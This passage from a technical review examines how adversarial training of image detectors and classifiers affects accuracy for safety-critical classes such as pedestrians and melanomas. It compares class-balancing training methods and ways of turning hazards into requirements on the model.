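Adversarial training made the detectors more robust. Under a strong attack on its predicted class labels, Zhang and Wang's detector scored a mean average precision of 29.1 on PASCAL VOC, against 1.5 for the baseline. The averages also clearly show a loss on clean images, but not how much of that loss was in detecting people.

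Chen and colleagues come closest to answering that, because they publish average precision for each of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, including "person". However, the table in their main text covers only attacked images. Under each of three attacks, the baseline scored between 1 and 4 on people, and the adversarially trained detector scored about 32. The trained detector's mean over all classes was between 20 and 22, so people were among the better-protected classes. It scored between 41 and 44 on cars, and between 3 and 9 on cows.

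An attack rarely improves a detector's score, so the hardened detector probably scored at least 32 on people in clean images, but this is a weak bound. The clean mean fell by 23.9 points. The loss on people could have been zero, if the other 19 classes lost 25.2 points on average, or far larger than the mean loss.

The good result for people may also not carry over to driving. Chen and colleagues noticed that the classes their attacks tended to fail on, such as cars and bicycles, mostly appear as large objects. Zhang and Wang list images with small objects among the cases that remain difficult for hardened detectors. Their detector also shrinks each image to 300 by 300 pixels. With a camera that has a 40-degree vertical field of view, a person 60 metres away would be about 12 pixels tall in such an image. A useful test would therefore report pedestrian recall by distance, because people close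 to the camera could dominate a single figure for the class.

Chen and colleagues designed their method to balance the classes. In the usual detection loss, a class with many objects in an image outweighs a class with few, and one object with an extremely high loss can outweigh everything else. They capped each object's loss, averaged the losses within each class and then averaged over the classes. The results only partly support class averaging. Compared with capping alone, it raised the score of the weakest class, cows, from 5.4 to 8.9 under one attack and from 5.0 to 6.9 under another, but lowered it from 5.8 to 3.3 under an attack that itself balanced the classes. For people, the two versions scored within a point of each other. On MS-COCO, whose images contain more objects and more classes, class averaging raised the mean score both on clean images and under attack.

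### Driving data

Choi and Tian used data much closer to the hazard. KITTI has three classes after their regrouping (car, cyclist and pedestrian), and they also built a set of traffic images from MS-COCO with eight classes, among them people, traffic lights and stop signs. The baseline's clean mean average precision was 80.10% on KITTI and 66.10% on the traffic images. They then hardened several versions of the detector and tested them under attack at a radius of 4/255, which gave these scores:

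| Training | KITTI, under attack | Traffic images, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28.43% | 22.17% |
| Zhang and Wang's method | 36.13% | 33.26% |
| Attacks on objectness only | 49.43% | 33.30% |
| Strongest of three attacks per image | 42.26% | 34.77% |

Hardening against attacks on objectness raised the detector's score under attack by 21 points on KITTI. But the results tables give no clean score for any hardened version, and they report scores under attack only as averages over the classes. If the detector lost as large a share of its clean score as the SSD detectors did on PASCAL VOC, that score would fall from 80.10% to about 54%. If it lost only a point or two, the gain under attack would seem to outweigh the loss. The smaller loss is plausible because Choi and Tian trained on the clean image alongside the altered one, which usually limits the drop in clean accuracy. Even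 if the clean average were 79%, the pedestrian score would still be unknown.

The study of laser-scanner detectors described at the start reports pedestrian scores on clean data before and after hardening. It is the most direct evidence about pedestrians, and the changes were small, which is encouraging. However, the detectors used measured distances rather than photographs, and the scores are average precision, not recall at the confidence threshold a car would use. A small loss on clean data can also be a sign that hardening achieved little, as with the camera detector that had no protection against tailored noise.

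*ARMOR* (2026) studies a detector with only one class, cars seen from the air, so averaging over classes cannot hide anything. The attack is a printed patch that hides the car. The study's main measure is the detector's average confidence over all the cars present, which can hide missed cars. A mean confidence of 0.7 could come from 100 cars that each score 0.7, or from 78 that score 0.9 and 22 that score zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the first detector finds every car and the second misses 22%. *ARMOR* also reports the standard deviation, which would reveal a difference that large, and uses average precision for its main results. The same approach would work for a pedestrian detector, as long as the tables also included recall at the threshold in use.

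### Methods that keep the clean score

Several teams have tried to reduce the loss of precision on clean images. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* proposes one method. *Using Feature Alignment Can Improve Clean Average Precision and Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Huang and Pan, 2020) proposes another, which guides the detector's intermediate layers during adversarial training so that they produce more useful features. One version uses knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from another. Xu, Huang and Pan tested the method on PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO and report that it improves both clean precision and robustness.

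Dual batch normalisation is meant to remove the loss entirely. Many networks use batch normalisation, in which a layer subtracts the mean of its values over a batch of images and divides by their standard deviation. Altered images produce different means and deviations from clean ones, so if a network trains on a mixture of both, its normalisation fits neither very well. Dual batch normalisation keeps separate statistics for clean and altered images, and the rest of the network learns from both.

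*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) applies this to detectors. For each image it creates one attack on the classification loss and one on the localisation loss, as Zhang and Wang did, and trains on the one that raises the total loss more. Training on both attacks, with separate statistics for each, worked less well, perhaps because it constrained the detector too much to fit the clean images. On clean MS-COCO images, the baseline scored 40.2, adversarial training 38.0, and the new method 40.5. The clean score improved for most of the 80 classes.

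This is good evidence that adversarial training doesn't have to lower a detector's mean clean score. It doesn't show the same for pedestrians, because some classes did not improve and an engineer would have to check whether "person" is one of them. Adversarial training also lowered the score by only about 5% in this experiment, against 30% or more in the earlier ones, so the method had much less to recover.

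The engineer must also choose one set of statistics for the detector to use on the road, because there is no way to tell in advance whether someone has tampered with an image. The clean statistics should give the best clean recall, but the detector may then be less robust than it was in a test with the other set. A safety case needs both figures from the same configuration. If a study quotes the clean score from one and the robust score from the other, no installed detector would match both.

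In 2021, Han and colleagues applied dual batch normalisation to classifiers of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, and reported better robustness without a loss of clean accuracy. This is encouraging for medicine, but evaluating the result still requires recall for each disease, and clean and robust results from the same configuration.

### Melanoma among other lesions

Medical papers call recall sensitivity. For melanoma it matters a great deal, because a missed one can mean that a cancer goes untreated.

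Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, tested whether adversarial training makes a classifier easier to explain. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on three of the seven lesion types in HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 skin images. The three types were melanoma, ordinary moles and benign keratosis (a harmless growth), with 800 training images and 299 test images of each. Their main results are saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence the output. The adversarially trained network's maps were sharper and lay mostly inside the lesion. For some melanomas they highlighted uneven colour, which doctors also look for.

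Margeloiu and colleagues plot overall accuracy but don't report sensitivity to melanoma. Retraining the later layers of the hardened network on clean images recovered about 3% of accuracy, but the network remained less accurate than the baseline. The saliency maps contain no information about the melanomas that the hardened network missed, because the team made maps only from images that the networks had classified correctly. Some maps also highlighted hairs or dark corners of the image, and maps of the same lesion differed between networks trained from different random starts.

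Using three classes of equal size makes the experiment cleaner but less realistic. In the full collection, the most common type of lesion has 58 times as many images as the rarest, and about one image in nine shows a melanoma. Margeloiu and colleagues note that researchers don't usually run adversarial training on such unbalanced data. The Gaussian theory suggests that rarity would add to the loss of accuracy on melanomas, which a balanced experiment can't detect.

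Li, Ma and colleagues (2024) repeated the set-up with six networks and published the accuracies in *Dynamic Perturbation-Adaptive Adversarial Training on Medical Image Classification*. Each figure in the table is the average over three networks, and the attack is 20-step PGD.

| Training | Larger networks, clean | Larger networks, attacked | Lightweight networks, clean | Lightweight networks, attacked |
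|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.81% | 12.00% | 70.77% | 12.56% |
| Adversarial training | 70.41% | 63.14% | 67.83% | 61.35% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 71.93% | 65.46% | 69.48% | 63.81% |

(Their average over all six baselines, 73.96%, doesn't match the two groups, which average 73.29%, so the group figures are safer to use.)

Adversarial training lowered the larger networks' clean accuracy by 5.4 points, or about 48 of the 897 test images. If accuracy fell equally in every class, sensitivity to melanoma would also fall by 5.4 points. If all 48 were melanomas, it would fall by 16 points, and by more if the network improved on the harmless lesions. With the new method, the corresponding drops would be 3.9 points and about 12 points, and the second could again be larger if the network improved on the harmless lesions.

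Li and colleagues report recall only as an average over the three diagnoses. Because there are 299 images of each, this average equals overall accuracy and gives no separate information about melanoma. They also show confusion matrices for two of the networks as coloured grids, and describe the colours on the diagonal as more even with their method. The counts behind the melanoma row would give the sensitivity for melanoma directly. With 299 melanomas, a sensitivity near 75% would have a margin of about ±5 points.

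Li and colleagues give each training image its own perturbation radius. Their method measures how much an attack raises the loss on the image and compares this with the batch average. If the loss rises more than average, the method treats the image as fragile and reduces its radius. Otherwise, it increases the radius. Li and colleagues argue that fragile images lie close to the decision boundary, and that attacking them too strongly lowers clean accuracy.

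This could help or hurt melanoma detection. If melanomas that resemble moles are fragile, the method would protect the network's ability to recognise them in clean images but train it less thoroughly against tampering with those images. That may suit a clinic that controls its own cameras, but it may not suit an insurer that receives photographs from people with a reason to alter them. The published averages don't show whether the method has this effect.

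*Addressing Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks in Smart Healthcare Perspectives* (Selvakkumar, Pal and Jadidi, 2021) shows that reporting sensitivity for each diagnosis takes very little space. Its pair of confusion matrices covers a normally trained network tested on 150 benign and 150 malignant lesion images. The network recognised 130 of the malignant lesions (87%) and 135 of the benign ones before a one-step attack, but only 18 and 15 after it. Because the network was not hardened, the matrices show how an attack changes sensitivity but not how hardening does. A second pair for a hardened network would complete the comparison.

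### How far CIFAR-10 can stand in

Without those figures, an engineer may be tempted to extrapolate from CIFAR-10. The general direction of that inference is reasonable because melanomas closely resemble moles.

The size of the accuracy loss on one dataset is a poor guide to the loss on another. Adversarial training multiplied the average clean error on CIFAR-10 by about 2.8, from 5.8% to 16.2%. In Li and colleagues' experiment, it multiplied the larger networks' error by only 1.2, from 24.2% to 29.6%. Selvakkumar and colleagues' network missed 13% of malignant lesions. The class-by-class multipliers from CIFAR-10, which ran from 1.8 to 3.6, would raise that miss rate to between 24% and 48% after adversarial training, while a multiplier of 1.2 would raise it to 16%. Estimates ranging from 16% to 48% are too far apart to use for setting a limit on missed cancers.

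Part of the difference may come from the strength of the training. Li and colleagues limited the total size of the change to each image to 0.3, whereas Margeloiu and colleagues had suggested a limit of about 4 for images of 224 by 224 pixels. The comparison is rough because it depends on how each team scaled the pixels. A clinic that trained its classifier against larger changes should probably expect to lose more accuracy on clean images than Li and colleagues measured. Li and colleagues' networks also began from training on ImageNet and had much higher baseline errors, which left less room for the error to grow by a large multiple.

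The problem is more basic for detectors, because they can miss a pedestrian altogether and CIFAR-10 has no background class from which to estimate how often that would happen. Every CIFAR-10 image belongs to one of ten classes, so a network that fails to recognise a cat must label it as something else, usually a dog. The distance between "person" and "cyclist" inside a detector could suggest how often it will confuse the two after adversarial training, but not how many faraway pedestrians it will miss.

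## Training methods that protect the weakest or most dangerous classes

Engineers can change the average loss that adversarial training minimises. Since 2021, researchers have published methods that give each class its own weight, attack strength or limit on errors, and most of them raise the accuracy of the weakest class in at least some tests. Whether a method helps with a particular hazard depends on what it optimises.

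### Different aims pick different models

Suppose engineers harden a camera model in four ways and measure each version's recall on clean images at the same pedestrian false-alarm rate. The numbers are invented.

| Training | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Traffic cone | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 88% | 95% | 72% | 23 |
| Aims for equal accuracy | 81% | 82% | 80% | 2 |
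| Aims for the best weakest class | 85% | 91% | 82% | 9 |
| Protects pedestrians | 95% | 92% | 70% | 25 |

The model with the 2-point gap is the best choice for equal accuracy, and the model whose lowest recall is 82% is the best choice for protecting the weakest class. But if the hazard is a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian, the best model is the one that recognises 95% of pedestrians, even though it has the widest gap and its weakest class has lower recall than the weakest class of any other model.

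Most published methods aim to equalize accuracy across classes or to maximize accuracy on the weakest class. Those goals are sensible for researchers who don't know how the classes will be used. A safety engineer knows the application and can say which class matters.

### Fair Robust Learning

Fair Robust Learning (FRL), which Xu and colleagues proposed in the paper that named the problem, limits how far any class may fall behind the average. Write *e_i* for the clean error of class *i*, *b_i* for its boundary error, and a bar for the average over all classes. FRL tries to solve

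$$\min_f\;\; \bar e+\bar b \quad\text{subject to}\quad e_i-\bar e\le\tau_1 \;\text{ and }\; b_i-\bar b\le\tau_2 \;\text{ for every class } i$$

The tolerances τ₁ and τ₂ are 5 or 7 percentage points in the experiments. The constraints treat clean and boundary error separately because weighting a class's robust error more heavily would also add weight to its clean error, so the method could not correct clean and boundary error independently.

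Training goes as follows:

1. Start from a model that has already had adversarial training, and set aside 300 training images of each class as a validation set.
2. Measure each class's clean error and boundary error on the validation set.
3. Update a multiplier for each class and each kind of error, φ ← φ + α(*e_i* − *ē* − τ₁) for clean error and likewise for boundary error. The multiplier rises while the class breaks its limit and falls, though never below zero, when the class has room to spare.
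4. Train further, with each class's errors weighted according to its multipliers.
5. Repeat until every class meets its limits.

A multiplier adds a penalty to the training loss when a class's error exceeds the limit. If the average clean error is 15.5% and the weakest class's error is 33.8%, a tolerance of 5 points above the average leaves an excess of 13.3 points, and the penalty keeps growing until reducing that class's error gives a lower total loss than leaving it as it is.

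Reweighting proved a poor tool for boundary error. When Xu and colleagues raised the weight on the boundary error of deer to as much as 4.5 times that of the other classes, the boundary error fell but the clean error rose, so deer gained little robustness overall. Enlarging the training radius for deer worked better, since it reduced their boundary error without raising their clean error. FRL therefore has a second tool, which enlarges the radius for classes with a high boundary error, up to a cap of 16/255. (The printed formula compares a class's boundary error with the tolerance alone, without adding the average. Taken literally, it would enlarge the radius for every class.)

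On CIFAR-10, with a tolerance of 5 points, reweighting alone lowered the weakest class's clean error from 33.8% to 22.5%, while the average rose only from 15.5% to 16.0%. Reweighting and larger radii together lowered the weakest class's robust error from 82.7% to 69.5%. No single model achieved both results. The model with the best robust error had a clean error of 26.8% in its weakest class and 17.0% on average.

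The weakest class had a clean error of 11.3% before adversarial training, which added 22.5 points. Reweighting removed half of that increase. A team that uses FRL should still expect a class like this to have about twice its baseline miss rate.

Neither model met its own limits on the test images. The weakest class's clean error is 6.5 points above the average in the reweighted model and 9.8 points above it in the combined model. Noise may be part of the reason, because with 300 validation images a measured error of 25% has a margin of about ±5 points, as wide as the tolerance.

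Protecting the weakest class doesn't always raise the average error. On SVHN, reweighting lowered the weakest class's clean error from 19.8% to 13.3% and the average from 9.4% to 7.9%.

*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reran FRL from its published code, using both tools. With a tolerance of 5 points, the weakest class's clean error on CIFAR-10 fell from 31.4% to 26.9%, close to the original result. Its robust error fell only from 81.2% to 80.6%, though it fell to 76.2% with a tolerance of 7 points. FRL's benefit on ordinary images therefore looks more dependable than its benefit under attack.

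### How strongly to attack each class

Sun and colleagues noticed that an attack needs fewer steps to fool the model on some classes than on others, and that the model assigns attacked images to a few labels more often than to the rest. Their method, Balance Adversarial Training (BAT), stops each attack at the decision boundary and trains on both the last version of the image that the model labels correctly and the first version it gets wrong. Easily fooled classes therefore get weaker attacks, whereas FRL gives them stronger ones. BAT also adds a penalty that pushes the model's scores for these borderline images toward being equal across all classes, so that no label gets most of the attacked images.

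In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, BAT beat FRL on both clean and robust error, with 25.9% and 70.3% in the weakest class. The robust figure, equivalent to 29.7% accuracy, was measured with a 20-step PGD attack. BAT's weakest class did worse in tests with stronger attacks. Zhi and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, and found a robust accuracy of 21.9% in the weakest class, against 18.8% for ordinary adversarial training. On SVHN, the weakest class scored 15.8% with BAT and 31.9% with ordinary adversarial training. Lee and colleagues used another strong attack on CIFAR-10 and measured 17.8% for BAT, against 20.9% for a TRADES model trained on the same schedule.

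BAT's gain on clean images held up better. Lee and colleagues found that BAT raised the weakest class's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.2% to 74.0%, and Zhi and colleagues found a similar gain. But on SVHN, they found that BAT lowered that accuracy from 87.2% to 79.8%, so an engineer can't assume even this benefit on a new dataset.

A larger radius for a weak class can also make the model less accurate on that class. When Lee and colleagues increased the radius for hard classes in plain PGD training, which uses only attacked images, the weakest class's clean accuracy fell from 64.6% to 54.9% and its robust accuracy from 18.3% to 15.2%. In TRADES, which also trains on clean images, the same change raised the weakest class's robust accuracy from 21.3% to 23.6%. Lee and colleagues suggest that when a model is trained only on heavily altered images of a class, and there are several other classes,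 it can assign the region around the clean images to one of the others. Enlarging the radius to protect pedestrians could therefore lower recall on clean images of pedestrians unless training includes those too.

Class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (CFA), which Wei and colleagues published in 2023, adjusts both the radius and the weight of the robustness term for each class as training proceeds. It also averages the model's parameters over the course of training, in a way designed to favour fairer versions. Lee and colleagues tested these parts separately on CIFAR-10:

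- TRADES alone had a robust accuracy of 20.4% in its weakest class.
- With CFA's class-by-class settings, this rose to 22.6%.
- With ordinary parameter averaging as well, it reached 23.2%.
- With CFA's own averaging instead, it reached 27.6%.

Most of the gain thus came from the averaging. The settings for each class added 2 points, which is about the size of the variation between runs. With the full method, the weakest class's clean accuracy fell from 67.2% to 65.2%, and the average fell from 84.1% to 79.8%. CFA would therefore have done slightly worse on a hazard that arises in ordinary traffic.

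Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images for each class. In *Taming the Long Tail*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) study data in which a few classes supply most of the images, on the grounds that an attacker can target rare classes as easily as common ones. Their method, RobustLT, gives rare classes a larger radius and common classes a smaller one, which moves the decision boundary away from the rare class. It also varies the attack strength between training rounds so that the attacked images don't change too abruptly. They prove in a Gaussian model that well-chosen radii can offset the imbalance, and they report more robust and more balanced models on unbalanced datasets. The method looks promising for melanoma, which is rare in most collections. But it favors rare classes whether or not they are dangerous, so in a driving dataset with fewer caravans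 than pedestrians, it could give caravans the larger radius.

### Weights that follow the weakest class

Worst-class adversarial training (WAT), proposed by Li and Liu in 2023, replaces the average in the training objective with the loss of whichever class is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{k}\;R_k$$

Here *R_k* is the average loss on attacked images of class *k*. Training on one class at a time would be unstable, so WAT gives every class a weight and updates the weights with Hedge, a standard rule from online learning. Hedge multiplies each weight by an amount that grows exponentially with the class's loss, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. A class that stays weak for several rounds soon gets most of the weight. CFOL, the method in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, optimizes the same objective with a related rule.

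An alternative is to limit how far the weights may stray from equal. Training then minimises the loss under the worst set of weights within that limit, an approach called distributionally robust optimisation. FAAL, a method from 2024, measures the distance from equal weights with the Kullback-Leibler divergence and finds the worst weights by solving an optimisation problem. Zhi and colleagues use a different distance, the χ² divergence, in their method CODAT, and this lets them write the worst weights down directly:

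$$w_k=\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\sqrt{\eta}\;\frac{R_k-\bar R}{s}\right)$$

In this formula *K* is the number of classes, *R̄* the mean loss, *s* the standard deviation of the losses across classes, and η the limit on the distance. If four classes have losses of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 2.4 and η is 0.5, the weights are about 0.09, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.55, so the weakest class gets more than half of the total. Using these weights is equivalent to minimising *R̄* + √η·*s*, the mean loss plus a penalty on the spread of the losses, so training needs no separate step to compute the weights.

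The penalty can harm strong classes, because the spread shrinks when a strong class gets worse as well as when a weak class improves. With η at 0.5, the formula gives a negative weight to any class whose loss is more than 1.41 standard deviations below the mean, so training would raise that class's loss. With ten classes, only an η of 1/9 or less guarantees that no class gets a negative weight. Zhi and colleagues typically choose a value below 1, which alone doesn't guarantee this. Before using the method, a safety engineer would want to check that pedestrians can never be a class whose loss is raised.

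### Holding back the neighbours

Methods that weight classes by difficulty reduce the weight of the easiest classes most. On CIFAR-10 those are vehicles, which the model rarely confuses with cats. An experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that some of this reweighting does not help the weakest classes. When they removed cars, frogs, ships and trucks from the training data, the clean error of the weakest remaining class was 32.6%, compared with 31.5% before. When they removed birds, cats, deer and dogs instead, that error was 6.4%.

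Lee and colleagues based their method, DAFA, on their theory that a class is hard when its neighbours are close. After 70 of 110 passes through the data with ordinary adversarial training, DAFA calculates the average probability that the model gives each label on attacked images of each class. It then compares the classes in pairs and moves weight from the easier to the harder. The amount moved is the probability that the model mistakes the harder class for the easier one, multiplied by the probability that it recognises the easier class and by a scale factor λ.

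Suppose the model gives attacked cats a 30% chance of being dogs and a 2% chance of being trucks, and recognises dogs with a probability of 40% and trucks with 70%. With λ at 1, DAFA moves 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 of weight from dogs to cats, but only 0.014 from trucks to cats. Each class's final weight multiplies both its loss on clean images and its training radius. Because DAFA calculates the weights only once, it adds almost no computation to training.

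On CIFAR-10, DAFA raised the weakest class's robust accuracy from 21.3% to 30.5%, while average robust accuracy fell only from 49.8% to 49.1%. Most of the gain came from the loss weights, which raised the class's robust accuracy to 28.1% with the radius unchanged. The weakest class's clean accuracy rose from 65.7% to 67.9%.

The scale factor shows how the two kinds of accuracy compete:

| λ | Clean accuracy, weakest class | Robust accuracy, weakest class |
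|---|---|---|
| No DAFA | 65.7% | 21.3% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 26.1% |
| 1.0 | 67.9% | 30.5% |
| 1.5 | 64.5% | 32.0% |
| 2.0 | 62.2% | 29.3% |

A researcher who tuned λ for robust accuracy would choose 1.5 and get lower clean accuracy in the weakest class than without DAFA. Someone worried about misses on ordinary images would choose 0.5.

In a driving model, DAFA would protect pedestrians mainly by lowering accuracy on classes that look like them. This is a good trade if the similar class is cyclists and the car brakes for both, but if it is signposts, the car will brake for signposts more often.

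Another way to act on neighbouring classes is to add a penalty based on the confusion matrix to the training loss. Benz and colleagues tried this with the matrix's entries, but it either lowered overall accuracy a great deal or hardly changed the gaps between classes. In 2025 Jin and colleagues found that a class's robust accuracy can differ a good deal between training and test images, which undermines methods that set weights from training results. They derived a bound on the weakest class's robust error that depends on the spectral norm of the confusion matrix under attack, and they add that norm to the training loss.

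The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. In a confusion matrix with its diagonal set to zero, each row lists the shares of one class that receive each wrong label, so the row's total is that class's error. With *K* classes, no row can total more than √(*K* − 1) times the spectral norm. For ten classes, a norm of 0.1 would guarantee an error of at most 30% in every class on the images measured. The norm does not account for how dangerous each confusion is, so it treats mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist the same as mistaking a pedestrian for empty road.

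### Seven methods under one test

Comparing results across these papers is risky because their attacks, training schedules and networks differ. Zhi and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 with seven methods, using the same ResNet-18 design, a perturbation radius of 8/255 and the published code for the competing methods. They measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | Clean, average | Clean, weakest class | Robust, average | Robust, weakest class |
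|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.8% | 65.4% | 47.0% | 18.8% |
| TRADES | 82.4% | 68.3% | 49.5% | 24.5% |
| FRL, both tools | 83.5% | 71.1% | 46.1% | 26.4% |
| BAT | 86.5% | 75.2% | 44.9% | 21.9% |
| CFOL | 81.4% | 64.7% | 43.0% | 22.1% |
| WAT | 80.1% | 65.2% | 46.8% | 30.9% |
| CODAT | 80.6% | 66.4% | 46.6% | 32.3% |

BAT and FRL give the weakest class its highest accuracy on clean images, while CODAT and WAT give it its highest accuracy under attack. WAT and CODAT leave the weakest class within one percentage point of its accuracy under plain PGD training on clean images. A team that picked CODAT for its worst-class robust accuracy would therefore see almost no reduction in misses on ordinary images.

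The table comes from Zhi and colleagues, who proposed CODAT, and it gives one figure per method without error bars. With 1,000 test images per class, each weakest-class figure has a margin of about ±3 points, so CODAT's 1.4-point lead over WAT could easily be due to chance. The table also leaves out CFA, FAAL and DAFA. Lee and colleagues trained CFA and DAFA on the same schedule, and DAFA had higher weakest-class accuracy both on clean images (68.5% against 65.2%) and under attack (29.7% against 27.6%).

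The ranking doesn't carry over reliably to other data. On STL-10, which has only 500 training images per class, Lee and colleagues found that FRL lowered the weakest class's clean accuracy from 39.3% to 31.3%. They had chosen FRL's settings to maximize worst-class robust accuracy, which may explain part of the loss. Medical datasets are often this small, so FRL's gains on CIFAR-10 may not hold for skin lesions.

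On CIFAR-100, the weakest class's robust accuracy is 1% with PGD training and 2% with CODAT, a difference of one image because the test set has 100 images per class. Zhi and colleagues summarise each method with a fairness elasticity coefficient, which compares the relative gain in the weakest class with the relative loss in the average. CODAT's coefficient is 2.81 on CIFAR-100 but only 2.03 on CIFAR-10, where 135 more images in the weakest class were classified correctly.

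### When the gap closes because good classes get worse

FRL's constraints allow a class to lag the average by up to 5 points. Training can satisfy them by improving the weak class or by lowering the average. The rest of the objective discourages lowering the average but doesn't rule it out.

After each pass through the data, the simplest method from Benz and colleagues raises the weight of every class below the average accuracy by 0.05 and lowers the weight of every class above it by the same amount. For a hardened ResNet56 under attack, this cut the gap between the weakest class and the average from more than 30 points to around 15. But the weakest class gained only about 7 points, and average robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, so more than half of the narrowing came from the other classes getting worse. The tradeoff was much better on clean images, where the weakest class gained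 about 16 points, going from roughly 30 points below an average of 78.9% to roughly 10 points below an average of 75%.

Sun and colleagues make the same criticism of FRL, that it helps weak classes by hurting strong ones. The figures of Xu and colleagues support this on clean images. Reweighting raised the average error by only half a point, but that average includes the large improvement in the weakest class. The average clean error of the other nine classes rose from 13.5% to 15.3%. In the rerun by Sun and colleagues, clean accuracy also fell. With a tolerance of 7 points, average robust error improved slightly, from 52.9% to 51.3%.

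Whether such a trade is worth making depends on which classes gain accuracy and which lose it. In the invented camera example, traffic cones are the weakest class, so FRL, WAT or CODAT would shift training effort toward cones, partly from pedestrians. The report on the new model would correctly show a smaller gap between classes and a better weakest class, but the car would fail to detect more pedestrians. Comparing accuracy alone would hide this problem because it gives every error the same weight, although hitting a pedestrian is far worse than hitting a cone.

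### Raising one class on purpose

Benz and colleagues also considered the case where one class matters more than the rest, with pedestrians in autonomous driving as their example. They raised that class's weight from 1 by a fixed amount and kept the others at 1. They tested this on cats, the weakest class in CIFAR-10. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Weight on cats | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
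|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on cats | 83.7% | 84.1% | 84.6% | 93.1% | 97.0% |
| Accuracy over all classes | 92.9% | 90.8% | 89.1% | 80.2% | 60.9% |
| Average recall of the other nine | 93.9% | 91.5% | 89.6% | 78.8% | 56.9% |

At the highest weight, the miss rate for cats falls from 16.3% to 3.0%, but the model gets 43% of all other images wrong. If it labels all of those as cats, only one "cat" output in five is correct. Smaller weights are also a poor trade-off, since raising the weight from 1 to 20 increases accuracy on cats by less than a percentage point and reduces accuracy on the other classes by more than four.

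Benz and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, so we can't tell whether the weights helped the network recognize cats or only made it predict "cat" more often. Lowering the confidence threshold would have the second effect without retraining, so the fair test is again a comparison at equal false-alarm rates. The overall accuracy of 92.9% also matches that of their normally trained network, so the table doesn't show what the same weights would do during adversarial training.

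A weight on a whole class ignores what the model mistakes it for. Zhang and Evans addressed this in 2019 with cost-sensitive robust training. Their method gives each kind of mistake a cost *C_cj*, as cost-weighted error does, but applies the costs to mistakes that an attacker can cause. The quantity to reduce is the cost-weighted robust error:

$$\sum_c \pi_c\sum_{j\neq c} C_{cj}\;\Pr\big(f(x+\delta)=j \text{ for some } \|\delta\|\le\epsilon \,\big|\, y=c\big)$$

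A mistake with a penalty of zero has no effect on training. For the camera, an engineer could set a high penalty for classifying a pedestrian as empty road, a low one for classifying a pedestrian as a cyclist, and none for classifying a cone as a vehicle. For a lesion classifier, the high penalty would be for classifying a melanoma as a harmless mole.

Zhang and Evans applied the costs to an existing training method that calculates a provable upper limit on what any attack within the radius can achieve. On small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, they substantially reduced the cost-weighted error and kept overall accuracy about the same. The guarantee also covers unaltered images, because the changes allowed within the radius include no change at all. If attacks can make the model mistake at most 5% of the test pedestrians for empty road, then it makes that mistake on at most 5% of them without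 an attack. However, provable training has mostly been practical for small networks and small radii, and a car's detector is a large network that does more than classify images.

A small change could let FRL protect a specific class. FRL currently limits each class's error relative to the average. An engineer could replace that with a fixed limit on the pedestrian miss rate, say 4%, and add a second limit on false alarms. The multiplier would then rise only while the model missed too many pedestrians, regardless of its errors on traffic cones. The validation set would need more than 300 pedestrians, because at that size a measured miss rate of 4% has a margin of error of about ±2 percentage points. None of the studies here tested this kind of constraint.

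## From a hazard to a requirement on the model

The 4% limit on missed pedestrians in the last example is invented. A real limit depends on how often a car meets someone in its path, what else in the car could prevent a collision, and how much harm is tolerable. Once an engineer has defined what counts as a miss, they can use estimates of these three things to calculate the highest acceptable miss rate for the model.

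### Why a class is not a hazard

"Pedestrian" is a label that a model gives to part of an image. The hazard is that the car fails to brake for a person in its path, and only some wrong labels lead to it. Calling the person a cyclist is probably harmless, but calling them background may be fatal. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) ranks such mistakes by severity, from one plus sign to four:

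| True class | Output: pedestrian | Output: vehicle | Output: background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | correct | ++ | ++++ |
| Vehicle | + | correct | +++ |
| Background | + | + | correct |

The bottom row looks too lenient for a fast road, because braking hard for nothing is dangerous there. But the top row changes how to read the first camera example. If only pedestrians labelled as empty road count as missed, hardening raised the miss rate from 5% to 14%, a factor of 2.8, compared with 2.5 when every wrong label counts.

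One hazard can also involve several classes. A car can fail to brake for a pedestrian, a cyclist or a wheelchair user, so a requirement about people in the road has to cover all of them. The pedestrian class also matters for a different hazard, needless braking, because the car may brake for a pedestrian who isn't there. That hazard requires a limit on false alarms.

The same missed detection can be harmless or fatal depending on how far away the pedestrian is. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay needs about 21 metres to stop. If its detector misses a pedestrian in ten consecutive frames at 30 frames per second, the car travels nearly 5 metres in that third of a second. It can still stop easily for a pedestrian who was 80 metres away when the misses began, but not for one who was 23 metres away.

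*Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) criticises ordinary detector scores for ignoring that some mistakes matter more than others, and proposes scoring detectors with a model of how critical each object is.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to test. Engineers have to define who counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the model must detect them, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate. Burton puts this in the form of a contract. Whenever an input meets the assumptions *A*, the output must meet the guarantee *G*, and the share of such inputs on which it does so must reach an acceptance criterion, *AC*:

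$$\Pr(G \text{ holds} \mid A \text{ holds}) \ge AC$$

For the camera, *A* could be "a person is in the car's path, in daylight, within 50 metres" and *G* could be "the model detects the person in time for the car to stop". Detection in darkness would need a separate contract.

### What counts as detecting a pedestrian

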